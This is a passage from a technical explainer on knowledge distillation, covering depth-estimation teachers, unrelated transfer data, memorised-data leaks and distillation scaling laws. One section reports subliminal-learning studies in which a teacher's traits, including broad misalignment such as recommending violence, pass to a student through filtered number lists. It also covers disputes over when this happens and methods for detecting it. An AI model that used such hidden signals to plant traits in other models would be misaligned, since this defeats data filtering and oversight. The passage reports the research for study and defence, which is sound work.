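These improvements hardly show on the standard tests. The large V2 student scored 94.6% on KITTI and 97.9% on NYUv2, compared with 94.7% and 98.1% for the first version. Yang and colleagues blame the test labels, which have the same faults as measured training labels, so a model that gets a mirror or a chair leg right can lose points. On DA-2K, the first version scored 88.5% and the large V2 student 97.1%. That gap is probably bigger than it would be on ordinary pictures, since Yang and colleagues chose many of the pairs because depth models, including their own, disagreed about them.

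But other tests support V2's advantage. In a public challenge on transparent and reflective surfaces, the first version scored 53.5% and V2 scored 83.6%. *MoGe-2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they place the edges of objects. On one set of real indoor scenes, the first version scored 3.7 and V2 scored 13.9.

### Why the teacher can label real photographs

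The teacher's encoder, which turns an image into features, was DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 had already been trained on 142 million images without depth labels. If it produces similar features for a rendered chair and a photographed one, a model that learns to estimate depth from the rendered chair's features can also do so from the photographed chair's.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training models with different pretrained encoders on the rendered images alone. These are the accuracies on real test images:

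| Pretrained encoder | KITTI (streets) | NYUv2 (rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| SynCLR, large | 65.0% | 46.9% |
| BEiT, large | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| SAM, large | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| DINOv2, large | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| DINOv2, giant | 94.7% | 97.9% |

All five models learned depth from the same exact labels, so the labels can't explain why some did so badly on real photographs. Siméoni and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having trained a depth model on V2's rendered images without changing the DINOv3 encoder. The model reached 96.7% on KITTI and 98.0% on NYUv2, so the encoder's ability to handle photographs must have come from its pretraining. The model's small lead over V2 is harder to attribute, because they also used sharper images and a larger decoder (the part that turns features into depth).

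*BRIDGE* (2025), which trained depth models on artificial images, also found that the large and giant versions of DINOv2 transferred well to real photographs, while the small and base versions did not. This is why small student models need teacher-labelled photographs most.

### What later models kept

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the V2 procedure for the single-photograph model in *Depth Anything 3*. The teacher still learned only from collections they class as synthetic, but there were now 20 of them. The student trained only on photographs labelled by this teacher. It scored 97.1% on KITTI, up from V2's 94.6%, and 98.8% on ETH3D, a set of laser-scanned scenes, up from 86.5%. Much of the improvement came from the teacher, which scored 97.2% on KITTI and 99.8% on ETH3D.

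For models that need distances in metres, Lin and colleagues reintroduced sensor measurements. They choose a scale and a shift that convert the teacher's relative depth to metres and best fit the available measurements, giving less weight to points that fit badly. The resulting labels keep the teacher's fine detail. Suppose the teacher gives three pixels relative depths of 1, 2 and 3, and the sensor reads 2.5 metres for the first, nothing for the second and 6.5 metres for the third. A scale of 2 and a shift of 0.5 fit both readings, so the second pixel gets a label of 4.5 metres.

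Training on these combined labels gave visibly sharper depth maps than training on the original measurements, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.7% on KITTI and from 96.9% to 96.6% on NYUv2. Some of the drop may come from faults that the test labels share with the measured training labels, but the KITTI drop is large enough that the teacher's labels may also have distorted the overall geometry.

Wang and colleagues believe that relying on rendered labels sacrifices accuracy. They use a model trained on rendered images to correct the measurements instead of replacing them. It compares its own prediction with the measured depth in one small region at a time, discards measured points that don't fit the local shape, and fills the gaps so that they join up with the remaining measurements. Comparing small regions matters because the model's estimates of overall distance are often wrong. They trained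 the same network on three versions of the data:

| Training data | Error in absolute depth | Error in relative depth | Edge sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 21.7% | 7.25% | 13.3 |
| Rendered and raw measured | 15.8% | 6.63% | 10.3 |
| Rendered and corrected measured | 16.5% | 6.53% | 12.5 |

The corrected labels kept most of the accuracy of the raw measurements and recovered most of the lost sharpness. However, the rendered-only model wasn't trained on any teacher-labelled photographs, so this doesn't test V2's full procedure.

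Developers still disagree about the best mixture of training data. *Depth Pro* (2024) trains first on real and rendered images, then on rendered images alone to sharpen the edges. *MoGe-3* mixes real and rendered images, while *PXDepth* (2026) uses only rendered ones. *EfficientDepth* (2025), a small and fast model, uses one collection of single photographs with measured depth and about six million teacher-labelled images. In surgery, where measured depth is scarce, *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) trains a teacher on rendered endoscope images, then trains a student of the same design on those images plus 25,000 unlabelled clinical ones.

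*The Midas Touch for Metric Depth* (2026) describes a way to train a student on teacher labels that have the wrong scale. The student receives a photograph and a few measured distances, and fills in the rest. In training, those distances come from the teacher's label. If the teacher overestimates the depths in a room by 20%, the given distances are also 20% too large, so the student still learns the correct relationship between them and the full depth map.

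The labelling run can also go wrong. *GTR* (2026) used Depth Anything 3 to label ImageNet photographs. By default, that model treats all the images in a batch as views of one scene. When a batch contained unrelated photographs, the labels typically differed by 68% to 233% from those the model gave each photograph alone.

### Images that still defeat the teacher

V2's teacher had trouble with things its rendered training images rarely contained. It placed some clouds too close and gave a person's head a different depth from the body. The first version avoided the sky problem by finding skies with a separate model and marking them as infinitely far away.

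Mirrors are harder. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested depth models on 123 real images in which annotators had marked the position of a mirror. The mirror fooled V2's students in 65% to 72% of the images, and the larger students did no better than the smallest. It fooled the newer Depth Anything 3 models in 76% to 80%. Those models trained on original depth labels, many of them measured, for the first 120,000 of their 200,000 steps, which may have made their results on mirrors worse. Sensors don't help, because they report distorted distances for reflected objects. In *When Depth Lies* (2026), giving sensor depth to models that answer questions about images cut their accuracy on collision risks near mirrors from 52.6% to 36.0%.

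Flat pictures can fool depth models in a similar way. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that single-image models predict false depth for printed pictures and videos on a screen. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collected 468 such illusions and found that the false depth can change when the surroundings change. A close-up of a poster of a street may look almost identical to a photograph of the street, with only the poster's edges or the wall around it showing the difference. More unlabelled photographs won't teach a student to use those clues if the teacher labels every such poster with the depth of a real street.

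## Unlabelled data that do not resemble the task

The depth models' students trained on real photographs, similar to those they would later process. Developers can't always get such data. A company may release a classifier without the photographs used to train it, or privacy law may protect the medical scans needed for a task. Developers then have to use whatever unlabelled data they can find. Students can still learn a surprising amount from these data, including things nobody meant to teach them.

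### Three mismatches

The transfer set may differ from the teacher's training data. In the example of sorting photographs into cats, foxes, dogs and rabbits, a teacher trained on daytime photographs will mislabel more pictures from a night camera. Dong and colleagues' teacher similarly gave poor labels to liquid alumina.

The transfer set may also differ from the images the student will be used on. The student then learns to match the teacher's labels on the wrong kind of image, even if those labels are excellent.

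If the transfer set contains no rabbits, the student has to recognise them without having trained on any examples.

The basic error bound, the teacher's error plus the disagreement rate, shows what a difference between the transfer set and actual use can cost. Both rates have to come from the inputs of actual use. Divide those inputs into groups. Let $t_g$ be group $g$'s share of the transfer set, $u_g$ its share in use, and $d_g$ how often student and teacher disagree within it. Then

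$$D_{\text{transfer}} = \sum_g t_g d_g, \qquad D_{\text{use}} = \sum_g u_g d_g \le \left(\max_g \frac{u_g}{t_g}\right) D_{\text{transfer}}.$$

Suppose 95% of the transfer photographs show daytime scenes and 5% show night scenes, but users send equal numbers of each. The student disagrees with the teacher on 2% of daytime photographs and 20% of night ones. It therefore disagrees on 2.9% of photographs like those in the transfer set, but on 11% of the photographs users send. If the teacher's error on users' photographs is 10%, the student's error on them is at most 21%. A developer who measured disagreement on the transfer set would have calculated a maximum of 12.9%.

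A developer who knows only the 2.9% and the shares of day and night photographs can still use the inequality. Night photographs are ten times as common in use as in the transfer set, so the disagreement in use is at most 29%. If the transfer set had no night photographs, the ratio would be infinite and the inequality would give no limit. The student could then disagree with the teacher on every night photograph, and the disagreement in use could reach 61%. Adding more daytime photographs would lower only the 2% disagreement on daytime photographs.

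The bound doesn't depend on how accurate the teacher's labels are on the transfer set. The transfer set could consist of teapots, for which "cat" and "fox" are both wrong, as long as a student that copies the teacher on teapots also copies it on foxes. No formula predicts whether this will happen, so researchers have tested it with data less and less like the task's.

### A student that never trained on a 3

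Hinton and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment after removing every 3 from the transfer set. The teacher had trained on all ten digits. The student made 206 errors on the test set, compared with 74 for the student trained on every digit. Of the 206 errors, 133 were on 3s, so the student recognised 87% of the 1,010 test 3s.

Most of the errors occurred because the student had learned a bias for 3 that was much too low. A bias is a fixed number that a network adds to a class's logit whatever the image shows. It partly reflects how common the class was in training, and the transfer set had no 3s. Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for 3 by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 33. The student then got 98.6% of the 3s right. Its errors on 3s fell from 133 to 14, while those on other digits rose from 73 to 95.

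"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton et al., 2015) describes an MNIST experiment in which the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, and 13.2% after its output biases for 7 and 8 were lowered by 7.6. A student that could answer only "7" or "8" would have got about 80% wrong.

The soft labels made this possible. The teacher gives an 8 whose left side is nearly open a higher score for 3 than it gives other 8s, so the student learns which shapes count towards a 3. The corrections make the results look slightly too good, since Hinton and colleagues chose them to minimise errors on the test set. To choose the corrections, a developer would need a few labelled examples, or at least a good estimate of how common each class is.

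Unlabelled data can also include every class but look different from the task's data. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used a teacher trained on three versions of MNIST and students trained only on the plain version. The students moved closer to the teacher's behaviour even on versions they had not trained on, such as coloured digits. In *Barnamala* (2026), a student trained on handwritten Devanagari characters from one collection correctly classified 76.6% of the digits in another, which came from different writers and scanners. A network trained on the original labels classified 62.7% correctly, although the two were equally accurate on the first collection. However, that network had trained only on images of digits, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

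### Pictures from other collections

*Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* replaced the whole transfer set with images from another collection. The student first trained only on these images, using the teacher's soft labels at temperature 1. In a further stage, it also trained on the teacher's labels for the original images.

| Task | Transfer set | Teacher | Student | Student after further stage |
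|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Caltech-256 | OpenImages | 68.2% | 64.0% | 76.5% |

A student trained only on pictures of shirts, shoes and bags classified 96% of handwritten digits correctly. In the other two rows, the unlabelled data are closer to the task. CIFAR-100 has none of CIFAR-10's classes but many similar ones, and OpenImages covers about 20,000 classes, which probably include most of Caltech-256's.

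The teacher and student in each row had the same design, so the teacher's score is also what direct training achieves. On Caltech-256, the student's final score was eight points higher than the teacher's. Training on ten original images per class raised the student's score from 64.0% to 71.6%, which was already above the teacher's. Unlabelled images from elsewhere can therefore be useful for a first stage of training, even where they are a poor substitute for the original images.

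Results were worse when there were more classes or when the teacher and student had different architectures. With ImageNet as the task and OpenImages as the transfer set, two students scored 55.6% and 59.5%, against the teacher's 72.0%. On the digits, a student without convolution scored 84% when its teacher also lacked convolution, but only 68.6% with the more accurate convolutional teacher. Two networks with different architectures can agree on images of clothing and still classify digits differently. Training on the original digit images removed most of the gap between the two students' scores.

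The choice of unrelated images also matters. In *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images*, Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017) had already used ordinary photographs to train students to recognise digits, and found that the complexity of the images was a key factor in how well the students learned.

### Long training on identical views

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, treat the technique as matching two functions. If that is the aim, any input will do, provided that both models receive exactly the same one. Their method has three parts:

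1. Both models receive the same crop of the same photograph.
2. Training blends pairs of photographs in random proportions. A blend of a cat and a sofa has no correct label, but the teacher still produces an output to copy.
3. Training lasts far longer than usual.

This method loses the convenience of storing labels in advance, because the teacher has to process every altered picture on every pass. Beyer and colleagues' teacher needed about ten times as much computation as the ResNet-50 student. When they tried stored labels on ImageNet, the student began to overfit after 600 passes. With the full method, the student's accuracy rose from 80.3% after 300 passes to 82.3% after 9,600, close to the teacher's 83.0%. The same long training on the original labels gave much worse results and also led to overfitting.

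Those students trained on pictures from the task itself. Beyer and colleagues then taught a student to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog using photographs from other collections. Training only on photographs of food gave about 30% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for guessing. ImageNet, which has more than 120 kinds of dog, worked as well as pet photographs or nearly so, though it could require extra-long training. The same was true of ImageNet when the task was recognising scenes. In both tasks, photographs from the task itself worked best.

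Students trained on food images learned to recognise breeds far less well than students trained on clothing images learned to recognise digits. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one possible reason is that the ten digits differ in a few strokes, whereas breeds differ in fur, ears and muzzles, few of which resemble anything in the food images.

### One photograph

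In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) used a single picture as the transfer set. They cut it into many small pieces, which they rotated, skewed and recoloured. They then altered the pieces further, for example by pasting part of one into another, and gave the same altered pieces to teacher and student. On CIFAR-10, a student of the same design as its teacher reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% with the 50,000 original training images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 73.8%, compared with 78.1%.

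The ImageNet experiment used a single picture of a busy street, which contains almost none of the thousand classes. The teacher, a ResNet-18, had 69.5% accuracy, and the student, a much larger double-width ResNet-50, reached 69.0%. Small students did worse, which limits the method's use for compressing models. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 taught by a ResNet-56 scored 52.4% with one picture and 67.0% with the original images.

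The picture has to contain plenty of detail. These are the accuracies of a smaller student that had trained on different pictures for 1,000 passes:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Hubble telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City street | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

A student trained on noise classified most digits correctly in Papamakarios's experiment, but in Asano and Saeed's it reached only 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as guessing.

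Altering the pieces heavily and training for longer also improved accuracy. The CIFAR-100 student scored 55.1% when the pieces were only flipped and cropped, and pasting pieces into one another raised this to 68.7%. On ImageNet, the large student reached 46.1% after 10 passes over the data and 69.0% after 200.

With a ResNet-50 as the teacher, pieces of the street scene gave 45.6% after 50 passes and pieces of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9%. Using those photographs whole gave 62.5%. Asano and Saeed report that pieces of the street scene worked better than pieces of the photographs, but the runs they compare had different teachers, and the street scene's teacher, a ResNet-18, was the better one for this purpose.

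They also varied how much of the teacher's output the student received:

| Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 93.3% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Five highest | 93.0% | 64.7% | not reported |
| Top answer only (hard label) | 91.9% | 60.8% | 43.8% |

Hard labels cost little with ten classes and 25 points with a thousand.

### Why a teapot can teach the difference between foxes and cats

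To see why, suppose a linear teacher calculates a score from two features of a picture: 3 × pointedness − 2 × roundness. It labels the picture "fox" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The student has to find the two weights, 3 and −2.

Give the teacher a teapot with features (1, 2) and a bicycle with features (2, 1). It scores them −1 and 4, so the student's weights must satisfy

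$$w_1 + 2w_2 = -1, \qquad 2w_1 + w_2 = 4.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -2$. The student gives every picture the same score as the teacher, although it trained on no pictures of animals. In general, copying a linear teacher with $d$ weights takes $d$ inputs of any subject, provided none is a linear combination of the others.

With hard labels, the student learns only that the teapot is a "cat" and the bicycle a "fox". Weights of 1 and −1 fit both labels, but for an animal with features (3, 4) they give −1, or "cat", while the teacher's weights give 1, or "fox". Each hard label rules out some weights but leaves a wide range of others.

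In *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean compare the information in hard and soft labels. A hard label among $N$ classes carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 10 for ImageNet, whereas a soft label for ImageNet consists of a thousand probabilities. They also tested soft labels in speech recognition, using data from the task itself. With 3% of the training data, a network trained on the original labels classified 44.5% of sound slices correctly. Adding soft labels raised this to 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of the teacher, which had trained on all the data.

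The inputs do have to vary in the right ways. If the teapot and the bicycle both had a roundness of zero, the student could not learn $w_2$ from their scores. Gradient descent starting from zero would leave that weight at zero, which is at least a cautious guess. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that this tendency of gradient descent helps the student. In its test on MNIST 0s and 1s with 100 transfer images, linear students closer to the gradient-descent solution generally made fewer errors than others that fitted the teacher's labels equally well.

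Deep networks have no such guarantee, because different inputs activate different parts of them. Random noise probably activates few of the features that an ImageNet teacher uses to tell one dog from another. A photo of a crowded street probably activates more, because it contains fur-like textures, curves and edges at many angles. When the unlabelled images differ too much from those in the task, *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) breaks them into parts and assembles the parts into new images that resemble the task's.

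### Memorised facts

If a student can recover the teacher's whole function from enough soft labels, it can also recover whatever the teacher has memorised. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tested this with random inputs and random labels. Such data have no pattern, so the teacher can only memorise them, and a student shouldn't be able to guess the label of an example it hasn't trained on.

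In their simplest case, the teacher is a linear classifier with 1,600 weights and two classes. It can memorise up to about 3,100 random examples, close to the theoretical limit of two per weight. The student receives the teacher's logits for 80% of the examples. By the same algebra as with the teapot, it can solve for all the weights once that 80% reaches 1,600 examples, which requires 2,000 in total. Between 2,000 and 3,100 total examples, the student also gets the other 20% right.

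They found a weaker version of the effect in GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students of the same design trained on its soft labels for part of the list:

| Share of list used for training | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%.

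The leak depends on the small probabilities, so it occurs only at high temperatures. Behrens and Zdeborová used a temperature of 20 for GPT-2. In their tests on small networks, setting the smallest probabilities to zero reduced what the student recovered. They suggest that the common practice of keeping only the highest scores, as Parthasarathi and Strom did, may prevent this kind of leak.

A student that copies the teacher this closely also fails where the teacher fails. In another experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 (after 112 the count returns to 0). They stopped training some teachers after these had memorised their training sums but before they had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students correctly answered sums that the teacher had memorised but that were missing from their own data. Like the teacher, they failed on sums that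 neither had trained on. At a temperature of 0.1, some students learned the rule and outperformed the teacher.

All of these data were artificial and the models were small, so nobody knows how much a large model would leak. But the results are a reason for caution about confidential records, because leaving a patient's file out of the transfer set may not keep it from the student if the teacher trained on it.

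### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the student copied the teacher's scores for the same classes it was tested on. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

The basic experiment is in their later paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026):

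1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a standing instruction that it loves owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation.
3. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The labels were hard, since the student received only the numbers the teacher wrote.

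Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misaligned more broadly, so that it recommends violence or crime in reply to harmless questions. They then had it generate lists of numbers, from which they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. A student trained instead on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless-looking ones, did so about 8% of the time. For students of aligned teachers, the rate was below 1%.

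Hidden references to owls in the numbers are unlikely to explain the effect. GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the preference when the numbers were in its prompt rather than its training data. The effect also mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step $\epsilon v$ towards loving owls. For an unrelated input, let $J$ be the matrix that says how the outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about $\epsilon J v$. A student that trains to copy them under a squared-error loss takes a first step proportional to $\epsilon J^\top J v$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's is

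$$v^\top (\epsilon J^\top J v) = \epsilon\,\lVert Jv \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves towards the trait unless $Jv$ is zero, which is rare. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix $J'$, and the overlap $\epsilon\,v^\top J'^\top J v$ can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of the result for shared starting weights. Their proof covers only one small step, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect will be after thousands.

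"Subliminal Learning" also demonstrates the effect on MNIST. The teacher was a small network that learned to classify digits with its ordinary outputs and had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match the extra outputs, on random images, could then classify most digits, but only if it started from the teacher's initial weights or from weights that behaved like them.

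### Disputes over the conditions

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a setting called the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

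The effect also depended on the prompt. After training with Qwen's standard opening instruction, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction and 12.9% when tested without one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Most of the effect came from changes at the word "Qwen" in the instruction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction such as "you love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it reproduce the numbers.

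Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict both the strict condition on starting weights and the claim about LoRA. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models, whose developers released versions that differ in known ways. The table gives the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only the students that beat every control student:

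| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So traits can pass between models that share neither, but usually only weakly. Some of the strongest cases, including a 61-point rise with nothing shared, may overstate the risk, because the largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, although their model was much smaller than Nief and colleagues'.

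Part of the signal is simply how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only these frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the size of this part seems to vary between models.

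Soft labels pass traits between different models much more easily. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, using text that the students wrote themselves. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss, most of the effect disappeared. Similarly, the student that learned about 3s from other digits learned from the teacher's probabilities for a digit it never saw.

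A developer who trains a student on a teacher's text can therefore avoid most of the effect by choosing a teacher with a different base model, but this gives little protection if the student trains on soft labels. Checking only for the teacher's known trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits, so a teacher that prefers emerald may make its student favour a similar colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looks for traits by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model. This method requires neither the teacher nor the training data.

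## Language-model pretraining, where true labels are free

In most of the cases so far, the teacher supplied labels that were not otherwise available. In language-model pretraining, the text already contains the labels. During this first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token of ordinary text from the tokens before it. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the text.

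Because true labels are free in pretraining, it is easier to measure how much a teacher's labels help. Researchers can compare the student with a model trained on true labels for the whole transfer set, which is just ordinary pretraining. Both models are trained on the same text, and the teacher adds only its probabilities for the next token. For example, if the text reads "she poured a cup of coffee", the teacher might give "tea" 50% and "coffee" 40% after "cup of", so the student learns from one sentence that either word could follow.

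Training on the teacher's hard labels, which keep only its top answer, would harm the student. Where people sometimes write "tea" and sometimes "coffee", real text contains each about as often as people use it, but the teacher's top answer is "tea" every time. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that students trained only on the top answer were overconfident, and that longer training made them more so.

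Developers have had mixed results with soft labels. Google's Gemma models and some of Apple's were better than they would have been with ordinary pretraining, but another group reported in 2024 that its distilled models were worse. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, set out to predict when distillation produces a better model than ordinary pretraining.

### A formula for the student's loss

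The teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on English web pages, with different pages for the teacher and the student. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. All results are given as loss, which is the cross-entropy on real text that the model has not seen.

For ordinary pretraining, they fitted this formula to 73 training runs:

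$$L = E + \big(A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is 1.22, the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training text. With the fitted values, the formula gives a loss of 2.24 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

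The formula for a student, fitted to 697 runs, is longer:

$$L_S = L_T + h\,\big(A'\,N_S^{-\alpha'} + B'\,D_S^{-\beta'}\big)^{\gamma'}$$

$$h = L_T^{-c_0}\,\big(1 + r^{1/f_1}\big)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training. The term added to $L_T$ measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The bracket in this term shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer. The factor $h$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

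The teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are the same.

This formula has a similar structure to the basic error bound, but it gives an estimate rather than an upper limit. Because every term is positive, it can't predict that a student will outperform its teacher. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' students did so when they were larger than the teacher. With enough training, those students fell back to the teacher's level, as Stanton and colleagues' students did on CIFAR-100.

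### The capacity gap

A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but widens the shortfall, and at some point the second effect wins. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Here is what the fitted formula gives for the student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, whose loss with ordinary training is 2.24:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.20 |
| 1.8 | 2.21 |
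| 1.5 | 2.28 |

The best teacher for this student has a loss just under 2.0. Teachers with losses of 2.2 and 1.5 both harm the student, although the first is slightly better than the ordinary model and the second is far better than the student could become. The last two rows go beyond the teachers that Busbridge and colleagues trained, but in their experiments, too, students got worse when the teacher became too strong.

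A simplified example illustrates how a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose a task has eight equally important parts, and a model masters a part by giving it a weight of 1. The student can learn only the first two parts, while the teacher can learn all eight. The squares of a model's weights can't add up to more than 2.25 for the teacher or 1.96 for the student. A teacher that learns only the first two parts gives each a weight of 1, and the student copies them at 0.99. A teacher that learns all eight equally can give each a weight of only 0.53. This teacher is much better overall, but the student learns its two parts at 0.53 instead of 0.99.

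The gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned as well as on its size. In a test on small artificial networks, Busbridge and colleagues kept the teacher's size fixed and increased its training data. The student improved at first and then got worse.

### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose the same student can use a teacher with a loss of 2.0 for free. The two formulas give these losses as the amount of text grows:

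| Student's training tokens | Ordinary training | Teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 1 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10 trillion | 2.10 | 2.11 |

At 100 billion tokens, ordinary training would need almost twice as much text to match the student. By a trillion tokens, the advantage is gone. The formulas are based on runs of up to 512 billion tokens, so the last two rows are extrapolations, and the formulas can be off by about 1%, or 0.02. But the pattern agrees with the paper's main finding that teacher labels save text and computation up to a threshold, and that with enough of either, ordinary training does at least as well. The threshold is higher for larger students. With unlimited text, a student with the ideal teacher only matches ordinary training, because the teacher changes how the student learns but not what a network of that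 size can represent, and a student with any other teacher does worse.

Beyer and colleagues' results with image classifiers seem to contradict this, because the teacher's labels had an advantage when training was very long. However, those students trained repeatedly on the same photographs, while the language models trained mostly on new text.

### What one budget buys

A teacher is rarely free. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Suppose the whole budget is 6 × 10²⁰ operations, exactly enough for ordinary training of the 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Money spent on the teacher leaves fewer tokens for the student:

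| What the budget has to cover | Student's tokens | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 billion | 2.24 |
| Student only | 100 billion | 2.20 |
| Student, and labelling by an existing teacher of 3 billion parameters | 50 billion | 2.23 |
| Student, and labelling by an existing teacher of 7.75 billion parameters | 28 billion | 2.26 |
| Student, and training a new teacher | 40 billion | 2.31 |
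| Student, training a new teacher, and labelling | 30 billion | 2.33 |

The two existing teachers both have a loss of about 2.0. The smaller one was trained on a trillion tokens and the larger one on 155 billion. The larger one takes so much compute to run that its student ends up worse than if it had been trained without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues therefore recommend teachers that are small for their ability when labelling is the main use of compute.

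Training a new teacher for only one student is clearly worse than training the student directly. In the fifth row, 60% of the compute goes to a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters that is itself slightly worse than the ordinary model. Busbridge and colleagues got the same result for every student size they considered. They argue that this is almost inevitable, because training through a teacher would have to work better than training directly for the desired objective. By the same rough arithmetic, training a teacher becomes worthwhile when around eight students of this size share it, if labelling takes no compute.

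(The paper also gives two examples of savings: three-quarters of the usual computation for a student with 500 million parameters, and half for one with 10 billion. It attributes both to the case in which the budget covers the teacher's training, which contradicts its own conclusion. They fit the case in which the budget covers only labelling.)

Storing the teacher's labels would avoid repeated labelling runs, but they are enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, the probabilities for one position take up about 129 kilobytes, and those for 2 trillion tokens about 260 petabytes. Amazon's speech researchers kept only the 20 highest scores per slice of sound, with no loss in performance. In language modelling, however, keeping only the 128 highest probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11, several times the advantage in the table. Giving the actual next tokens in the text a weight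 of 30% as labels brought the loss back to within 0.01 of that from training on all the probabilities.

### Twenty-four teachers for one student

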